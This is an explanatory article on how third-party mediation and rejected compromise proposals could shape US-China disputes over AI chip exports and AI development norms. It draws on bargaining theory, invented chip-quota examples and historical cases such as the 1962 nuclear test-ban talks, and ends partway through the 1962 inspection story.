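# International mediation and compromise proposals in disputes over AI compute and AI development

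## The disputes over AI chips and AI development, and what a mediator does

In international mediation, a third party helps the parties to a dispute reach an agreement that they remain free to refuse. Diplomats have mostly used it in wars, border disputes and trade disputes. Governments, above all those of the United States and China, now also disagree about who may buy and use the most advanced AI chips and what limits should apply to the development of AI models. As of December 2026, the two governments deal with each other directly on both issues. Outsiders have hosted talks and written proposals, but no government has publicly taken on the role of mediator.

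### Compute and the rules that depend on it

Compute is the processing power needed to train and run AI models. Developers measure it in operations (single additions or multiplications) or, more crudely, in numbers of chips. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model predicts its training data well. For a leading model, this takes many thousands of specialised chips running together in a data centre for weeks or months. Answering users' questions afterwards takes more chips still. Evertiq reported the official US position in *US launches “Pax Silica” initiative to secure global AI supply chains* (2026): this century "runs on compute and the minerals that feed it", as the last one ran on oil and steel.

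Governments can also control chips more easily than the other ingredients of AI. Code and ideas can be emailed across borders, but advanced chips must be physically shipped, and they come from very few factories, which depend on machines from even fewer suppliers. Governments use this bottleneck through export controls, which are national rules that require a licence to sell or ship listed goods, in this case AI chips and the machines that make them. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The number of operations is only a proxy for the model's capabilities, which are harder to measure.

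Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States and China. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations scientific panel's estimate that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power among the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. A count by country can mislead because companies can rent chips abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from foreign data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips, The Straits Times reported in *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

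### Two disputes

The dispute over access is about three ways of getting compute: buying chips, buying the machines to make them, and renting time on chips in someone else's data centre. The United States restricts all three. Its newest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers data centres in third countries that rent computing to Chinese firms, as unwire.hk reported in *特朗普稱美國只願向中國賣舊款晶片 全面協議仍在磋商* (2026). China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures the day before, according to Jornal do Comércio's *China ameaça retaliar se EUA restringirem acesso remoto a chips de IA* (2026). China has some available, because it dominates the supply of several minerals that chipmakers need, including gallium and germanium, and has for now only paused its curbs on selling them to the United States.

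The other dispute is over norms of development, which covers several questions that people often treat as one. One is pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier AI development by agreement, without necessarily stopping it. Others are whether developers must let outsiders test a model before release, which decisions humans must keep for themselves (such as the use of nuclear weapons), and whether governments should tell each other when an AI system causes a serious incident. In September 2026 the two governments agreed on an incident channel, through which each can notify the other. They have no agreement on pacing, and García Herrero (2026), in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, concluded that neither government intends to slow down.

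Anyone drafting a compromise faces a different problem in each dispute. American officials tend to see China's acquisition of an advanced chip as a loss for the United States, so there may be few terms on chip access that both countries prefer to no deal. In the dispute over norms for AI development, both countries would suffer from a runaway system or an AI-designed pathogen, but agreement is difficult because each would like the other to accept the disadvantages of caution.

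The disputes over AI chips and AI development are hard to separate in practice. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay that called both for a slowdown with Chinese cooperation and for continued restrictions on chip sales to China. Associated Press, in *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), reported that China's foreign ministry spoke of "fearmongering" in response and that the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Chinese officials are likely to read a proposal to pace AI development as a proposal about chips if it leaves the chip controls in place.

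### What Washington wants and fears

The Trump administration wants to stay ahead in AI. After Xi Jinping's visit in September, Trump said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (The Irish Times, *Are global controls needed for AI?*, 2026). Most of the administration's other positions follow from that aim: keeping the best chips from Chinese firms, building supply chains that do not run through China, and rejecting any international body with authority over American developers. Trump told the United Nations that he would oppose any "globalist scheme of control".

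Washington's fears are partly about speed and partly about theft. Trump argues that regulation would let China overtake the US. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of large-scale distillation, or training one model on another's outputs (The Straits Times, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). China called the charge groundless. But Washington also wants some things that only Beijing can give. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the incident channel, and in May he said the two countries would work to "make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models" (AFP in The Straits Times, *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*).

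The American position on chips is less settled than the rules suggest. Trump said on 20 November that he wanted China to get only older chips and would not mind if it got none. He then gave the standard argument for selling, which is that if the United States refuses, the Chinese will "make them themselves" (The News International, *Trump says only older US chips should go to China*). Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has generally favoured some exports.

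### What Beijing wants and fears

Chinese officials want an end to what they call the abuse of export controls and the overstretching of national security. They also want rules made through the United Nations, where China can count on support from many countries. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council in September that states should form a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". In July, China set out its doctrine of digital sovereignty in a UN paper, under which each country chooses its own path in digital technology. Xie Feng, the ambassador in Washington, asked Americans not to draw an "iron curtain" around AI and spoke of installing "guardrails and brakes" together, according to *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026).

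The fear behind this is that the United States will use safety as a pretext to contain China and secure an American monopoly. Before the September summit, a social media account with links to Chinese state media wrote that substantive talks could start only once the United States had shown that safety rules bind its own companies equally. A second fear, closer to an American one, is that others could use AI to attack China's critical information infrastructure. Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, warned of this and singled out the models of Anthropic and OpenAI.

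Beijing may not want as many American chips as it can get. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in September that China had not taken up Trump's offer of advanced chips, as IANS reported in *China ignored US chip offer, says Lutnick* (2026). Lutnick was arguing against loosening the controls further, so he had a motive to say this. Still, a government building its own chip industry has reasons to turn down a supply that the seller can cut off, and a mediator who treats chip sales as the obvious thing to offer China could misjudge how much China would concede in return.

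### The middle powers and the two blocs

Middle powers are states with diplomatic or industrial weight but no leading frontier AI developer of their own. They want access to American chips and cheap Chinese models, and some say in the rules. They fear depending on the United States and China. Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said that access to advanced AI for countries such as Britain and Germany "depends on the whims of policymakers in Washington and Beijing" (The Korea Times, *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn*). Middle powers' requests on norms are fairly modest. In a speech, Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister of state, asked for enough common ground on evaluation, safeguards and incident reporting "so that competition does not become recklessness" (The Straits Times, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident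 reporting*, 2026).

Both large powers are recruiting these states. The American grouping, Pax Silica, began in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on AI supply chains, from minerals and energy through semiconductors to models. The Pax Silica Declaration never names China, but its passages on dumping, overcapacity and "excessive dependencies" almost certainly refer to it. Tanner and colleagues counted 24 signatories after a summit in June 2026. On 15 November, the United States and nine other participants went further in San Francisco. They declared the protection of sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure a shared endeavour and resolved to set up working groups, according to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026).

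The Chinese counterpart, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), has a different legal form. It is an intergovernmental organisation with a founding agreement and a seat in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement on 16 July 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026), and the number had reached 38 by mid-August (Stanciuc, *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, 2026). Its stated purpose is international cooperation and global governance on AI, and Beijing presents it as a way for developing countries to get both the technology and a voice.

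Kazakhstan joined both within about three weeks. American officials then drafted a letter to 35 governments that included the line "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing" (Reuters, cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*). The State Department has since said openly that a trusted partner in Pax Silica cannot also engage substantively in initiatives with a "competing vision".

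Singapore is in an awkward position. It was a founding signatory of Pax Silica, signed the San Francisco text, and in September was considering an invitation to join WAICO, as The Straits Times reported in *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc* (2026). It is also one of five countries for which the new American rule adds licence requirements on advanced chips. A state in that position has strong reasons to want the dispute settled, but it could lose a lot by antagonising either side. The blocs can hardly mediate, since each is led by a party to the dispute.

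### Why a promise about computing needs checking

If both governments promised to train no model above a certain size, an outsider with satellite pictures and electricity records could tell that a data centre exists and is busy, but not whether its chips were training a forbidden model, training a permitted one or answering customers' questions. The same chips can do all of these, and the operator can switch between them without altering the building. Each side would therefore have to consider that it might be the only one complying. Verification, the gathering and judging of evidence on whether a party keeps its commitments, is meant to remove that worry. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, thinks it cannot be done for AI: "we don't have trust and we can't verify." Whether he is right depends largely on engineering, in particular on what chips, meters and inspectors can reveal without giving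 away commercial and military secrets. Separate declarations by each government do not avoid the problem, as China-US Focus pointed out, because somebody still has to find out whether they are true.

### What a third party can do

Diplomats distinguish several kinds of outside help by how much the outsider decides. A third party providing good offices hosts talks and passes messages but does not propose terms. A mediator may propose terms, which the parties may reject. In arbitration, the parties agree beforehand to accept the outsider's decision as binding. Arbitration seems unlikely to work for AI chips. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that even dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and an administration with that view is unlikely to let an outsider rule on its export licences.

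Scholars commonly divide mediation in the broad sense into three levels of activity, a scheme that goes back to the political scientists Saadia Touval and William Zartman. At the lowest level, the mediator carries messages and brings the parties together. A fair example from AI is the talks in Geneva in July and October 2023, where three North American AI companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, met Chinese experts to discuss the technology's risks. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, led the talks, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and state-backed institutions, and no large Chinese AI company took part.

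At the next level the mediator formulates terms. The think tank Strategic Foresight Group did something like this in June 2026 when it proposed a global compact on extreme AI risks, which ICT4Peace described in *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026). The leaders of Finland and Norway did too in September, when they called for mandatory testing and a possible international institution. Washington and Beijing had not asked for either proposal, so both came from outsiders without a mediator's mandate.

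At the highest level, a mediator adds rewards or pressure, as the United States did with aid to Egypt and Israel around the Camp David accords of 1978. No third party has done this in the AI disputes. Instead, the United States and China are using rewards and pressure on countries that might otherwise mediate between them. Washington threatens to exclude countries from Pax Silica, and Chinese officials reportedly offered Southeast Asian governments "exclusive privileges" for backing China's framework.

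### How much mediation there has been

There has been very little mediation in these disputes, and apparently none over chips. Most of it has consisted of hosting talks. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, while experts from the two countries met unofficially in Thailand, as DefenseScoop reported in *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). Such unofficial dialogue, known as Track 2, brings together experts or former officials who do not commit their governments. The longest-running series on AI and national security, between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, began around 2019 and has met regularly in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024). Despite its neutral venue, the official Geneva round "failed to deliver meaningful progress",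 according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

Professional mediators have come closest to mediating this dispute, but have not quite done so. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Geneva body that has worked in many armed conflicts, co-hosted four expert meetings on AI and international security in 2024 and 2025, which Tsinghua CISS summarised in *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But the experts were Chinese and European, and they discussed military AI, including scenarios such as a system that misidentifies a civilian ship. Before the United States and China announced their channel for AI incidents, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had urged them to talk, as Infostart noted in *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026). He encouraged them from outside, while the channel was an American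 proposal that came out of direct contacts between the two governments.

Even participants in unofficial talks have tended to leave trade questions to governments. In October 2025, American and Chinese participants in a dialogue on the digital economy agreed on a joint text, which the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025) published. The text points to high-level bilateral negotiation on rare earths and the Entity List (the American register of foreign firms that need special licences), with no role for a third party.

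## How a proposal that both sides reject can still shape an agreement

A government that rejects a compromise usually keeps negotiating, and both sides now know the proposed terms. This can affect the eventual agreement in five ways. The mediator learns from the replies what each side could accept. Each side comes to expect the other to settle on the proposed terms. A government can accept the mediator's terms without appearing to give in to its rival. Officials copy definitions and technical annexes from the rejected draft into the next one. Finally, allies or voters may punish a government for having refused. Experiments give some support to the claims that a proposed number draws negotiators toward it and that terms are easier to accept from a neutral party. The other claims rest more on theory and on what negotiators report.

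### An invented example with chip numbers

In a hypothetical example, one government controls exports of an AI chip and another wants to import it. The seller would allow at most 400,000 chips a year. The buyer would not make the concessions the seller wants for fewer than 300,000. These limits are their reservation points, the worst terms each would accept rather than have no deal, and neither government knows the other's. Both would accept any number from 300,000 to 400,000, which is the bargaining range. In public, the seller has offered 200,000 and the buyer has asked for 500,000. A mediator proposes 350,000, and both refuse.

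Both governments refuse 350,000 chips even though each prefers that number to no agreement. Governments refuse acceptable terms for many reasons. The seller may suspect that the buyer would settle for 310,000. The buyer may not want to be the first to say yes, or may dislike another clause. If both had refused because the number itself was unacceptable, the seller's maximum would be below 350,000 and the buyer's minimum above it, so no number could work. A refusal alone is weak evidence about whether the terms were acceptable, so the mediator has to find out why each side refused.

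In the next round, 350,000 can serve as an anchor, a number that draws later offers towards it. The seller hints at 330,000 and the buyer at 370,000. The gap has shrunk from 300,000 chips to 40,000, though neither side has accepted anything.

Suppose the buyer will accept no fewer than 300,000 chips and the seller will supply no more than 250,000. Both would reject 275,000 or 280,000, and no other number would work either, so only a new term can help. Perhaps the buyer asks for so many chips because it expects the seller to cut off supplies in a bad year. If the seller guaranteed deliveries for five years, the buyer might settle for 230,000, and both sides could then accept any number from 230,000 to 250,000. Inspections of where the chips end up could also raise the seller's maximum.

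The real dispute over the newest chips may be closer to this second version. Taken literally, Trump's and Lutnick's remarks on chip sales in the autumn of 2026 describe a seller who would sell almost none and a buyer who does not much want them. But both men had reasons to talk that way whatever the two sides' true reservation points were.

### What the mediator learns from the replies

In direct bargaining, accepting an offer is risky. A government that accepts 350,000 shows its rival that it would settle for that number, and the rival may ask for more. A mediator can reduce this risk by sending both governments the same terms and asking each to reply in confidence. If both accept, the mediator announces a deal. If either refuses, it announces only that there is no deal. A government that accepted can then work out that the other refused, but one that refused never learns whether the other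 accepted.

After a failed round, the mediator asks each government separately what would have to change. A government might answer that it can tolerate the proposed number but not the reporting rule, which shows the least favorable terms it would accept much more clearly than its public statements do. The mediator can use these answers to write the next draft without disclosing them.

The economists Hörner, Morelli and Squintani modelled this process. They started from the premise that sovereign states, unlike litigants, have no recognised authority to which they could credibly hand the decision. In their model, a mediator who can only recommend terms does as well as an arbitrator who can enforce them. For this to work, the parties must report to the mediator confidentially, and the mediator must sometimes obscure what it has learned, so that a strong party cannot tell from the recommendation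 that its opponent is weak.

People do not behave quite as the model requires. Economists at Columbia University had subjects play a conflict game with and without a mediator. The subjects were more honest with the mediator than with each other, but they did not reach peaceful outcomes more often, even when the mediator was a computer running the theoretically best programme. The best outcome depended on almost complete honesty, and small lies did the liars little harm but led to a good deal more conflict. A mediator of the chip dispute should expect private replies to be more informative than public ones but should not take them at face value.

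A bluff to the mediator can also harm the person who makes it. Some mediators ask each side to rate several hypothetical packages before anyone makes an offer, because a party that has called a package acceptable will find it awkward to reject it later. But suppose a plaintiff would settle a lawsuit for $50,000 and tells the mediator that the minimum is $75,000. The plaintiff may start to treat $75,000 as the target and see $50,000 as a loss.

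### How a refused number becomes a focal point

A focal point is an outcome that people expect each other to choose because it stands out. In the standard example, described by the American Economic Association, the economist Thomas Schelling asked students where and when they would go to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate beforehand. Many chose the clock at Grand Central Station at noon.

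Focal points help people who want the same thing, such as two people looking for each other. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, argued that they also matter in bargaining, where interests conflict, as they do when two governments divide chips, and that they matter even when the parties can talk. Within the range of deals that both sides prefer to no deal, each would rather concede than lose the deal, and each suspects the other would too. Either side could therefore improve on any given number by insisting, but neither has a good reason to insist on one number over the next. Each tries to guess where the other expects it to stop conceding. In Schelling's account, the guessing ends at an outcome that differs in kind from its neighbours, such as an equal split, a river, a precedent or a mediator's suggestion. Even if the case for that outcome is weak, its supporters can at least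 ask "If not here, where?" in reply to any objection.

One of Schelling's puzzles involves a mediator with no power. One person has lost $16 and another has found it. The loser offers a $2 reward and the finder wants half. Each must write down a claim without further discussion, and if the claims add up to more than $16, both get nothing. A mediator suggests to each of them that the loser take two thirds and the finder one third, perhaps rounded to $11 and $5, and leaves without waiting for an answer. Schelling's respondents all accepted the rounded figures, though the only reason to choose them was that the mediator had mentioned them. These were informal exercises with small samples, and Schelling expected a mediator's suggestion to have less influence when people can communicate.

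In the puzzle most relevant to refused proposals, two players win a prize only if they choose the same letter, though they prefer different letters. One of them proposes R. Schelling argued that R remains the best choice even if both players would now like to avoid it, because they could not expect to agree on any other letter. Similarly, after the two governments in the chip example reject 350,000, each still knows that the other has read the number, and each will compare the next offer with it.

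Schelling thought he saw this in actual negotiations. Mediators' proposals often seemed to win acceptance through "a kind of resignation" and not because the parties found them especially fair. A number of oil-royalty arrangements in the Middle East converged on a 50–50 split within a few years of the Second World War. Such cases are suggestive, but parties of roughly equal strength might also agree to a 50–50 split, so the cases cannot show whether the number was chosen because it was obvious or because it matched the balance of power. The puzzles, though informal, come closer to separating these explanations.

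### Why it matters who wrote the terms

A negotiator who makes a concession worries about what the other side will conclude from it. In Schelling's example, someone who has been demanding 60 per cent can hold firm at 50, but if he drops to 49, the other side will assume that he is going to keep conceding. A mediator's number can provide a similar stopping place. A buyer that reduces its demand from 500,000 chips to the mediator's figure of 350,000 can explain why it stopped there. It can also tell its own public that it accepted the mediator's terms rather than the seller's.

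The evidence that this matters comes from psychology. Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger of Stanford University gave the name reactive devaluation to people's tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. Ross (1995), in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*, discussed the best-known experiment, which dates from the 1980s. The researchers stopped pedestrians in the United States and described a drastic reduction in nuclear weapons by both superpowers. The terms were the same for everyone. Some people heard that they came from President Reagan, some that they came from the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, and the rest that they came from a group of unspecified policy analysts. The researchers then compared how many people in each group thought the plan either favoured the United States or treated both sides evenly:

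| Supposed author | Share who found the terms favourable or even-handed |
|---|---|
| Reagan | 90% |
| Policy analysts | 80% |
| Gorbachev | 44% |

The proposal did nearly as well when attributed to the analysts as when attributed to the Americans' own president, and 36 points better than when attributed to the adversary. This is encouraging for a mediator, but the respondents were passers-by rather than negotiators, and they judged whether the terms were fair to their country, which is different from being willing to sign. The experiment also included only Americans, and a mediator needs both publics to react this way.

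A later test with real peace plans partly fills that gap. *Reactive devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" peace proposal*, by Maoz, Ward and colleagues, found that Israeli Jews rated their own government's plan less favourably when they believed the Palestinians had written it. In a second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs each rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side.

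*Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements* (2010) points out that someone who is unsure what a proposal is worth can reasonably value it less because an opponent supports it. The opponent may know of a trap. People may also reject terms out of spite, or because an offer makes them think the other side would concede more. Having a neutral party make the proposal reduces all of these problems to some extent. In an experiment on lawsuits, the legal scholars Russell Korobkin and Chris Guthrie found that if the defendant had treated them badly, people playing the plaintiff were less likely to accept a settlement from the defendant than from a mediator. If the defendant had been polite, it made no difference who proposed the settlement. Relations between Washington and Beijing are closer to the case in which the defendant had behaved badly.

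Some devaluation seems to have nothing to do with adversaries. In an experiment Ross described, students imagined that a professor had used their unpaid research in an article and might compensate them with $900 or co-author credit. Students who were offered one valued the other more. Stanford students likewise liked plans for the university to sell its South African assets more while the plans were hypothetical than after the university had adopted one. The parties to a dispute would presumably devalue a mediator's text too, simply because it had been offered.

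One side's rejection of a proposal can make it more attractive to the other. In *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction to a concession* (Maoz, 2006), Israeli Jews read a news report about a concession that Israel had proposed. Those who read that the Palestinians had rejected it rated it more highly than those who read that the Palestinians had accepted it. The effect appeared among doves but not among hawks. A mediator's proposal that both sides reject might likewise look better to part of each public, because each would see that the rival disliked it. This is a guess, since the concession in the experiment came from the respondents' own government. There is better support for advising mediators not to let one side's acceptance leak before the other has replied.

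### What later drafts take from a refused one

Most of an arms or trade agreement consists of definitions, counting rules and procedures. An agreement on chips would have to settle what counts as one chip, how to compare different models, whether rented chips count towards the limit, and who reports what to whom, and when. Specialists can spend months on such questions. A government that rejects a proposed limit of 350,000 chips as too high or too low has no strong reason to reject the counting rule too, and the officials who write the next draft will probably start from the rejected proposal's annex, especially if some of them helped to write it.

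This may be the least visible way a refused proposal has influence, and possibly the most important. Schelling observed that much of the skill in bargaining goes into setting up the problem before formal talks begin. A committee that must divide costs is already constrained by whether its instructions use the word "dues" or "taxes", by which statistics its staff prepare, and by its members' earlier negotiations. He also noted that parties often divide things in the same shares they had agreed in an earlier, logically irrelevant negotiation.

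The chip example shows why the unit matters. If the rejected draft counts chips, 350,000 old ones count the same as 350,000 new ones, and the seller will want the limit to apply only to old models. If it counts computing operations, the buyer could choose fewer but better chips under the same limit. Two governments that adopt the draft's unit while rejecting its number have already settled part of their dispute. A party that dislikes this can use a tactic Schelling suggested, which is to offer several definitions of every term so that no single reading of the problem stands out.

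### What refusal can cost

If private talks fail, a mediator can publish the terms it proposed. Allies, companies and voters can then read the text and judge a government's refusal for themselves. The government has to explain what was wrong with the text, and if its explanation is poor, refusing a similar one later becomes politically harder. Shamir (2007), in *Public Opinion in the Israeli-Palestinian Conflict*, describes this kind of negotiation as a two-level game, which leaders play "over the table" with their opponents and "behind the table" at home.

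Schelling explained the influence of public opinion somewhat differently. When opinion seems to force both parties towards the obviously fair solution, they may be responding less to the pressure than to the signal. Each government sees that the public considers a certain outcome reasonable, and expects the other government to see it too. On this view, publishing a proposal also makes it more of a focal point, and this could happen even where voters have little power over their leaders.

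In the AI disputes, the audience that matters may be abroad. Because Washington and Beijing compete for the support of middle powers, each has some reason not to look unreasonable to states such as Singapore or Kazakhstan. A proposal those states had endorsed would be harder to dismiss than one from a think tank. But refusal can also be popular at home, and some of Trump's supporters would presumably applaud him for rejecting a UN proposal.

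Publishing a proposal also undermines the other mechanisms. Governments will be less candid with a mediator who may publish, and a leader who has denounced a text on television will find it harder to accept most of it a year later, so it makes sense to exhaust the private round first. If that round fails, the mediator can publish the terms without disclosing what either government said about them.

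### How a proposal can make agreement harder

The best-known objection comes from research on labour disputes. In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator may set any wage. If the union and the employer expect the arbitrator to split the difference, any concession they make beforehand moves the midpoint against them, so they stop making concessions. Researchers call this the chilling effect. The same could happen with chips. The mediator's 350,000 was halfway between the offer of 200,000 and the demand for 500,000. If a seller who expects the mediator to split the difference opens at 100,000 and the buyer answers with 800,000, the midpoint becomes 450,000, which is more than the seller would accept even as a last resort.

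The strength of the effect remains unclear. As a remedy, the economist Carl Stevens proposed in 1966 that the arbitrator must choose one side's final offer without changing it, so that an extreme offer is likely to lose. But in a 1992 laboratory experiment by Orley Ashenfelter and colleagues, subjects failed to reach agreement at least as often under this final-offer rule as under conventional arbitration. Henry Farber argued in 1981 that arbitrators may only appear to split the difference, because the parties place their offers on either side of the award they expect.

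Mediation should suffer less from this problem than arbitration because nobody has to accept the result. A mediator can reduce the danger further by basing the number on something other than the two demands, such as the chips needed for an agreed list of civilian uses. A government may still refuse 350,000 because it expects the next draft to fall between 350,000 and its own demand. The mediator can guard against this by announcing that it will revise a term only if a party gives a reason for refusing it.

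Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own reservation point, and neither can be sure that a deal is possible, no voluntary procedure without outside money will close every deal that would benefit both. This is because each side gains by exaggerating, and any procedure that makes honesty worthwhile has to let some of those deals fail. The theorem covers every sequence of offers, refusals and private messages, including those that go through a mediator.

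The size of the loss depends on how uncertain the parties are. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each government's reservation point is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 600,000 chips, and that every chip is equally valuable. The best possible procedure then produces a deal only if the bargaining range is at least a quarter of that span, or 150,000 chips. The range from 300,000 to 400,000 is only 100,000 wide, so that deal would fail. On average, the procedure secures about 84% of the possible gains, but it loses 7 out of every 16 deals that would have helped both sides, all of them deals with small gains.

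A mediator is bound by the theorem but can change the situation it applies to. It can find outside money, add a second issue to trade against the first, or supply facts that do not depend on either party's word, such as an engineering estimate of how many chips a given use requires. If such facts narrowed both reservation points to between 250,000 and 450,000, the required width would fall to 50,000 and the deal could go through. This is one reason to think a technical annex may help the next round more than the proposed number does.

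A bad proposal can also become a focal point. Schelling pointed out that an obvious outcome may favour one side. Contributions to UNRRA, the relief agency of the 1940s, came to a flat 1% of gross national product, a round number that was also what the United States had wanted. In AI, negotiators might keep copying a compute threshold from draft to draft even after better algorithms had made much smaller training runs just as dangerous.

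A focal point can even leave everyone worse off. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose to be friendly or aggressive. If both are friendly, each gets 50. If both are aggressive, each gets 20. If only one is friendly, that player gets 0 and the aggressive one gets 40. Being friendly is rational only if a player thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to be friendly. Players who expect aggression will therefore be aggressive, and neither can gain by switching alone. Myerson concludes that only someone whom both recognise as a leader or authority can move their expectations to the better outcome.

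That lets a mediator correct a bad focal point as well as create one, and a review date in the text would help. But Myerson adds that the new outcome must be one that no party can gain by departing from alone. A number outside the bargaining range fails this test however often people repeat it, and so does a limit on training that either side could profitably break without detection. The government with the larger staff and the better-prepared first draft also still has an advantage.

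### When a refused proposal is likely to matter

A mediator can put these questions to a proposal before presenting it and again after both sides have refused.

- Is there a bargaining range, or does the text contain a new term that could open one? If not, the rest of the list hardly matters.
- Do both governments need a settlement, and does waiting hurt both of them? Zartman and Touval (1985) trace a mediator's leverage first of all to the parties' need for a solution.
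- Did they object to the number, the timing or a particular clause, and not to the whole idea of an agreement?
- Did each reply privately, and will the same mediator, or someone with its notes, be there for the next round?
- Do the terms stand out, with no rival proposal that is equally prominent?
- Would each public believe that the other side did not write them?
- Does the mediator have a reason for the number other than that it lies halfway between the demands?
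- Could officials lift the definitions and counting rules out of the draft and use them with different political terms?
- Will anyone whose support the refusing government needs notice the refusal and mind?

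## What became of four earlier compromises that were refused

In 1991 the European Community refused a draft agreement on world trade, but ministers signed most of it a little over two years later. Three other well-known compromises fared worse. The United States and the Soviet Union bypassed a plan from neutral countries for a nuclear test ban, although a 1996 treaty shares much of its design. A Brazilian and Turkish deal on Iran's uranium had almost no lasting effect that can't be explained by an earlier plan. No government has managed to replace the inspection system for biological weapons that the United States rejected in 2001.

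### The eight-nation plan for a nuclear test ban

By early 1962, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had spent more than three years negotiating a treaty to end nuclear tests. The main obstacle was underground testing. Seismometers could pick up many underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the Western governments wanted the right to inspect the site of a suspicious tremor. Soviet leaders regarded inspectors as spies. The American and British draft treaty of April 1961 called for international control posts on Soviet territory and a yearly quota of inspections. In November 1961 the Soviet government proposed instead that each country rely on its own instruments, with no international control.

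On 16 April 1962, eight countries that belonged to neither alliance submitted a joint memorandum to the disarmament conference in Geneva. They were Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (now Egypt). They suggested building on existing national observation posts and adding new ones if the parties agreed. An international commission of scientists, perhaps from non-aligned countries, would process the data. If the commission could not explain a tremor, it would consult the country concerned, and the parties "could invite the Commission to visit their territories". The eight did not suggest a number of inspections.

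Both sides accepted the memorandum as a starting point for talks, but each rejected the other's reading of it. Zorin and Dean (1962), in *Communication Dated 31 May 1962 From the Co-Chairmen*, reported that the Soviet government would treat it as a basis for negotiations, while Washington and London accepted it as "one of the bases". Semyon Tsarapkin, the Soviet negotiator, argued that inspectors could come only when the host country chose to invite them, according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Twelfth Meeting* (1962). Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, thought the text obliged a country to invite the commission whenever the commission considered a visit essential. In the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Eighteenth Meeting* (1962), Dean mocked the Soviet version as inspection by "engraved invitation"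 and pointed out that a government that had just tested a bomb in secret would not send one.

The eight had left the memorandum vague on purpose. Ethiopia's delegate told the conference that it was not a blueprint for a treaty, and Dean listed some of the gaps: the size of the commission, its voting rules, its staff and its budget. The vagueness made it easy for both sides to accept the memorandum in April, but by May they were arguing mostly about what it meant. A British delegate told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that the eight wanted the nuclear powers to negotiate rather than interpret the text.

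The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee*, a confidential message, shows that the American delegation accepted the plan but "carefully hedged" its remarks, so that it appeared to explore the plan without giving up any part of the American position. The delegation also reported that the quarrel over interpretation had deterred the eight from explaining their document, and it advised that any new American move be "at least superficially" related to the memorandum. A government can evidently refuse a compromise by praising it, and the eight made this easier by not settling what their key sentence meant.

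The memorandum's sponsors still believed it had achieved something. In October 1962 Burma's delegate, James Barrington, said that it had "certainly unfrozen the situation", according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 1249th Meeting* (1962). Moscow now accepted an international commission that it might invite onto its territory, and the Western powers had moved towards national stations and fewer inspections. Barrington was defending his own side's work, but the Western design did change. The draft treaty that the United States and Britain tabled on 27 August 1962 had nationally manned stations under international supervision, which was much closer to the memorandum than their 1961 draft. New research on detection also contributed, and Dean later attributed the lower American numbers to results that the Defense Department had announced in July.

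### Three inspections against seven

On 19 December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy that the Soviet Union could accept two or three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban. He thought this would settle the matter because he believed the US negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet deputy minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that Washington might accept between two and four. Kennedy replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that the only number Dean had mentioned was between eight and ten. Khrushchev considered his offer a serious concession, but it did not produce an agreement.

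Nobody has fully explained the misunderstanding. In *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, Dean (1963) denied suggesting three inspections. He said Kuznetsov reminded him that he had once spoken of a "small" number, and that he then decided to say what "small" meant. No neutral party was in the room or kept notes.

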